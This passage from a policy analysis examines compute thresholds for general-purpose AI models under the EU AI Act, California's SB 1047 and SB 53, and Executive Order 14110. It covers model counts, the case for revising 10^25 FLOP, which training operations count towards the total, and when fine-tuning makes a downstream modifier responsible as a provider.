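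The Commission began enforcement with few people. Its evaluation unit had a staff of 36 a few days before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups urged the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare, including their compute use.

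A weakness of the threshold is that it relies on the provider's own estimate of training compute. The Act has no equivalent of Executive Order 14110's duty to report large computing clusters, which would have given regulators a second source of information. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests comparing a provider's hardware-based estimate with one based on the model's parameters. It also suggests monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers to find undeclared training runs.

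### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI's most recent published list of models above 10^25 FLOP runs to mid-2025 and contains 33. It names another 22 that are probably below the threshold but might not be. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10^26. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the true number could be as low as 5×10^25.

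Much of the list is inferred, because many companies no longer publish the size of their models or training data. Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It estimated some others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when tested on models with known compute. An error of that size could mean that a model estimated at 2×10^25 was actually below the EU threshold. Epoch AI gives no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o3, but judges that they probably exceeded 10^25.

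Totals also depend on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI does not count variants built on the same base model, so its 33 could correspond to many more products. These counts do not cover late 2026, when the number must be considerably higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The threshold, which covered a handful of models in 2023, would then cover a large part of the industry.

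### The power to change the number and the 2026 review

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts itself and that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. This power is broader than the one in California's SB 1047 because the AI Act has no fixed cost condition to limit the effect of lowering the compute threshold.

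The article gives two reasons for updating the threshold, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, which can justify opposite changes. More efficient hardware makes larger training runs affordable, so frontier models use more compute, which is a reason to raise the threshold. If the aim is to cover models with a given level of capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach that level with less compute.

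Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their companies. France has an obvious interest, since two models from the French company Mistral exceed the current threshold, at about 1.1×10^25 and 2.1×10^25 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism, presumably one easier to use than the one in Article 52. The Commission planned to brief member states on the update in September 2025 and preferred to keep it separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

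In February 2026, the Commission's list of priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months.

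The EU amended the AI Act that summer through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of July 8, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It mainly changed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives the new starting dates for those rules as December 2027 and August 2028. Article 51 kept its figure of 10^25, and no published delegated act has replaced it since, so the full enforcement powers took effect with the number from 2023.

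### Whether to raise it

The Act's wording supports a higher threshold, because the systemic-risk class is meant for the most advanced models and Grok-3's training compute was already 46 times the threshold by early 2025. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A unit of 36 people could examine 20 models closely but could hardly do the same for 200. A higher threshold would also spare second-tier developers from having to prove, model by model, that they are behind the leaders.

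Tying the threshold to the largest known training run would be one way to keep it up to date. If it were set at a tenth of Grok-3's compute, the threshold would have been 4.6×10^25 in mid-2025. Six of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a compute figure are above that. In Epoch AI's median projection, only 11 models released in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. However, companies keep the size of their runs secret, so a developer could not be sure in advance what the threshold would be, and one competitor's huge run could suddenly raise it.

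Benchmarks are another option. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores on several tests into one measure and comparing the result with a reference model chosen by the regulator. This would measure capability more directly, but some of the proposed tests, such as the coding test HumanEval, barely separate leading models because they all now score close to the maximum. Benchmarks could help decide which models leave the systemic-risk class but not replace the notice required before training.

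The case for keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is that the same amount of compute now produces more capable models. Pistillo and colleagues cite a rate of algorithmic progress that doubles the effectiveness of training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 1.6×10^26 FLOP using the methods of late 2023, which is more compute than any model had used by then. If GPT-4 justified scrutiny in 2023, an equally capable model still does, because the arrival of stronger models has not made it safer. The growing role of reinforcement learning and of compute used after training also justifies a wide margin.

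Raising the threshold to 10^26 would be hard to defend on this evidence. It would have excluded 23 of the 25 models with compute estimates on Epoch AI's list, including GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025 as its largest model. A smaller increase, perhaps to 3×10^25 or 5×10^25, would fit the Act's definition better and still cover most leading models. But it would shift work from companies to the Commission, which would have to find the dangerous models below the new threshold and designate them one by one, under criteria it has put off revising.

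## What counts towards the total: cumulative compute and fine-tuning

To compare a model with a threshold, its developer has to know which operations to add up. Training often has several stages, and developers also merge two models into one or use models to write new training data. Other companies may download the finished model and train it further. The laws differ on how much of this work counts and on who is responsible for the result.

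### The wording of the laws

Executive Order 14110 gave the least guidance on what to count. Its threshold referred to the computing power used to train a model and did not mention fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. Companies could reasonably have counted fine-tuning as training, but the order did not specify whether to add its compute to that of the original run. Compute used to generate synthetic data (training data written by an AI model) fits the wording less well, because generating data does not itself train a model.

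Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Under recital 111, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, this total includes computation used for activities and methods intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The recital does not mention reinforcement learning or model merging. Recitals, which form the Act's preamble, help courts interpret the law but are not binding.

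The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) worded its main test much like the federal order's. It had a separate test for fine-tuning a model that was already covered, but did not specify whether a developer's own later fine-tuning or generating synthetic data counted towards the main total of 10^26 operations.

SB 53, the California law in force since January 2026, has a clearer rule. It requires developers to count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It is the only one of the four texts to name reinforcement learning, but it does not mention synthetic data.

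By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. A cumulative count makes it harder for developers to tell in advance, because they often do not know at the start how much fine-tuning will follow.

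### The Commission's list

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines contain the most detailed rules. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission thought training methods were too varied and changing too fast for a complete list, so it gave examples.

| Operation | Counts? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes | Contributes to capabilities |
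| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes | The provider needed all the samples to select the ones it kept |
| Training the weights of models that the provider merges or builds on | Yes | None given |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | May be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No | Do not improve the model |
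| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | Help only through lessons that humans learn |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | None given |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No | None given |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None given |

This count applies to the 10^25 threshold. For models outside the systemic-risk class, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters, including when a provider checks a model against the 10^23 indicator.

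The rule on synthetic data covers the forward passes that produce the data. If a model writes 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. This compute counts unless the data are public, regardless of who generated them, so a provider that buys private synthetic data would have to find out or estimate how much compute the seller used.

In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues had advised against counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They thought such data was much like human-written data, and that it would be difficult to tell which model had produced a given text. They also did not want to treat companies that generate their own data differently from those that get it elsewhere. But they acknowledged that under recital 111, synthetic data generation counts. The Commission followed the recital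 but exempted the public data whose origin would be hardest to trace.

They did want to count the compute used to generate data whose value depends on the current state of the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4×10^13 operations, while training on it took about 10^11. Counting parameter updates alone would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute. Reinforcement learning in language models is similar, because the model writes many attempts and then learns from them. The Commission does not mention these attempts by name, but they are synthetic data that the provider normally keeps private, so they should count.

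In distillation, a developer trains one model, often a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another, called the parent. The Commission exempts the compute used to train the parent, but apparently not the forward passes in which the parent produces private data for the new model. It treats reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, the same way. One reason for such exclusions, according to Erben and colleagues, is that it is exceptionally difficult to measure how much of the compute spent on training an auxiliary model carries over to the main one. But leaving out the parent's training compute makes the total a worse guide to a distilled model's capabilities, since some of them come from that training.

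The Commission's guidelines may overcount the compute used for merged models. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a single mixture-of-experts model, the total under the guidelines is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would have counted only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. For models that share a base, they would have counted the base only once.

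The exemption for experiments may also become harder to apply. It assumes that a human learns from the experiments, and the guidelines do not address research in which an AI system designs the next experiment itself.

### Number formats and the margin of error

All operations count equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, as under Executive Order 14110. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. The count is meant to indicate capability, so weighting it by precision would add work for little benefit.

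Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The European Commission allows this margin because some estimates have to be made before training is complete.

Erben and colleagues had proposed a stricter procedure, in which providers would have made one estimate from the hardware and another from the model's parameters, then reported the geometric mean (the square root of their product). In 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the true figure was the geometric mean, a gap of that size means each estimate was off by less than 20 percent, within the Commission's margin. But the gap varied a lot from model to model, and a second estimate would have helped reveal the larger errors.

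The margin matters most close to the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6PD, the training compute is

6 × (4×10^11) × (4×10^12) = 9.6×10^24 FLOP,

which is just below 10^25. During training, the company also uses the model to generate 1 trillion tokens of private synthetic data. This requires only forward passes, at about 2 operations per parameter per token:

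2 × (4×10^11) × 10^12 = 8×10^23 FLOP.

If the original 4 trillion tokens already include any synthetic text the company trained on, nothing else needs to be added, and the total is 1.04×10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. The total would be the same if the company discarded nine tenths of the synthetic text.

With a 30 percent margin, an estimate of 1.04×10^25 means the true figure could be anywhere from about 7.3×10^24 to 1.35×10^25. A model with any estimate between 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 could be above or below the threshold. The Commission bases the duty to notify on the estimate, so this company must notify, while one with an estimate of 9.6×10^24 does not have to. The notice requires rounding to two significant figures, which turns 1.04×10^25 into 1.0×10^25, the same figure as the threshold.

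### When another company modifies the model

The AI Act does not specify when a company that changes someone else's model, known as a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission borrowed a principle from its guidance on ordinary products, under which an important change to a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. For AI models, the modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change.

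If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP, if it doesn't.

It can also be unclear who is modifying the model. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without handing over its weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and who controls the weights may be an important factor.

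A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its changes and the new training data, and its copyright policy and public data summary need to cover only the data used in the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties. These duties can apply even if the modification uses less than 10^25 FLOP. If the original model was trained with 2×10^25 FLOP, the modifier becomes a provider when the modification uses more than about 6.7×10^24 FLOP.

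The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Erben and colleagues estimated that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model learns from example answers, used about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, training after pretraining used about 20 percent of total compute, an unusually high share at the time. That is a quarter of its pretraining compute, still below the one-third limit. The Commission called the limit "primarily forward-looking" and expected more modifiers to become providers as they used more compute.

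### SB 1047's fixed limit

SB 1047's final text set fixed thresholds for fine-tuning: at least 3×10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model past both would have created a new covered model and taken on all the duties of its developer. The cost was again based on the average market price of cloud compute, measured at the start of fine-tuning. On Clark's 2024 H100 estimate, 3×10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the operation count was the stricter condition.

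Under an earlier amendment to the bill, which Mowshowitz quotes in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original model's training compute would no longer have counted as a derivative of it. Mowshowitz suggested clarifying that "fine-tuning" included further training in the style of pretraining. A later version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, had the fixed limit of 3×10^25 operations but no cost condition. Legislators added the $10 million cost condition before the final vote.

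The two approaches can give opposite results. Suppose a company uses 4×10^25 operations, at a cost of $12 million, to fine-tune a covered model that took 2×10^26 operations to train. The price per operation is a little under half of Clark's 2024 figure. The fine-tuning meets both parts of SB 1047's test. Under the EU indicator, the limit is a third of the original compute, or 6.7×10^25 operations. The fine-tuning used only a fifth, so the company does not become the provider.

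But if the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the EU limit falls to 3.3×10^24. The same fine-tuning run is then 12 times the limit, so responsibility for an identical model can depend on what its first developer has disclosed.

Under SB 53, the company would probably have no duties as a frontier developer, because it used only 4×10^25 operations itself. The fine-tuned model's total is 2.4×10^26, but AGORA's copy of the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold.

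### Fixed against relative limits

The Commission chose a relative limit because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the size of the model. Training on a billion new tokens takes a hundred times as many operations for a 100-billion-parameter model as for a 1-billion-parameter model. A fixed limit would treat the same change differently depending on the model's size.

But a relative limit can cover very small projects. For a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, the one-third limit is 3.3×10^22 FLOP, which would have cost about $23,000 at Clark's 2024 price. The duties at that level are light, but SB 1047 would not have covered such a project.

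A relative limit also becomes very high for the largest models. Any model covered by SB 1047 had more than 10^26 operations, so a third of its compute was always more than the bill's limit of 3×10^25. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the EU limit would be 3.3×10^26, more than ten times California's. The 4×10^25 operations in the example are slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch. A company would face the EU's systemic-risk duties if it trained a new general-purpose model with that much compute, but not if it used the compute to improve a stronger model.

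A fixed limit seems better for the most advanced models. It is also easier to apply, because anyone who modifies a model can tell from their own records whether they have reached the limit. A fixed limit goes out of date, but SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the fine-tuning threshold every year along with the main one.

### Cheap fine-tuning

Neither limit covers small amounts of fine-tuning, which can change a model considerably. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45 to 68 percent on a school mathematics test after fine-tuning that used about 2 percent of its original training compute. They also examined Tülu 405B, a version of Llama that the research institute AllenAI had trained to prefer better answers. One stage of that training took about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of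 the compute used to train the original model. It raised the average test score only from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues warn that such methods can greatly improve specific abilities that matter for systemic risk. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, a danger that SB 1047 explicitly mentioned.

The Commission holds the first provider responsible for assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout the model's life. It shifts responsibility when a modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute because, in its view, the first provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should include them in its assessment. That is plausible for common techniques, such as training a model to stop refusing requests, but less so for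 specialised work with data the provider has never seen. The one-third figure is also only an indicator of whether the model has changed significantly, so the Commission could in principle treat a modification that uses little compute as significant.

SB 1047 would have stated the first developer's responsibility more directly. It required safeguards against critical harms from the covered model and its "derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The developer's safety protocol had to explain how its tests accounted for later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The bill covered only harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model had caused or materially enabled.

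The final text of SB 1047 required fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million both for a fine-tuned copy to count as a derivative and for it to count as a new covered model. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the duty to test for the effects of later modifications applied regardless of their cost.

SB 53 dropped most of this. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 1047 would have required developers to take steps against downstream misuse, while SB 53 does not make them liable for it. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of its own model, and large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial.

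Another approach would be to classify modified models by how their behaviour has changed. A study in the Joint Research Centre's collection proposes this, and the European Commission (2025) says the collection informed the guidelines. A behavioural test could detect an important change however little compute it took, but only after someone had modified the model.
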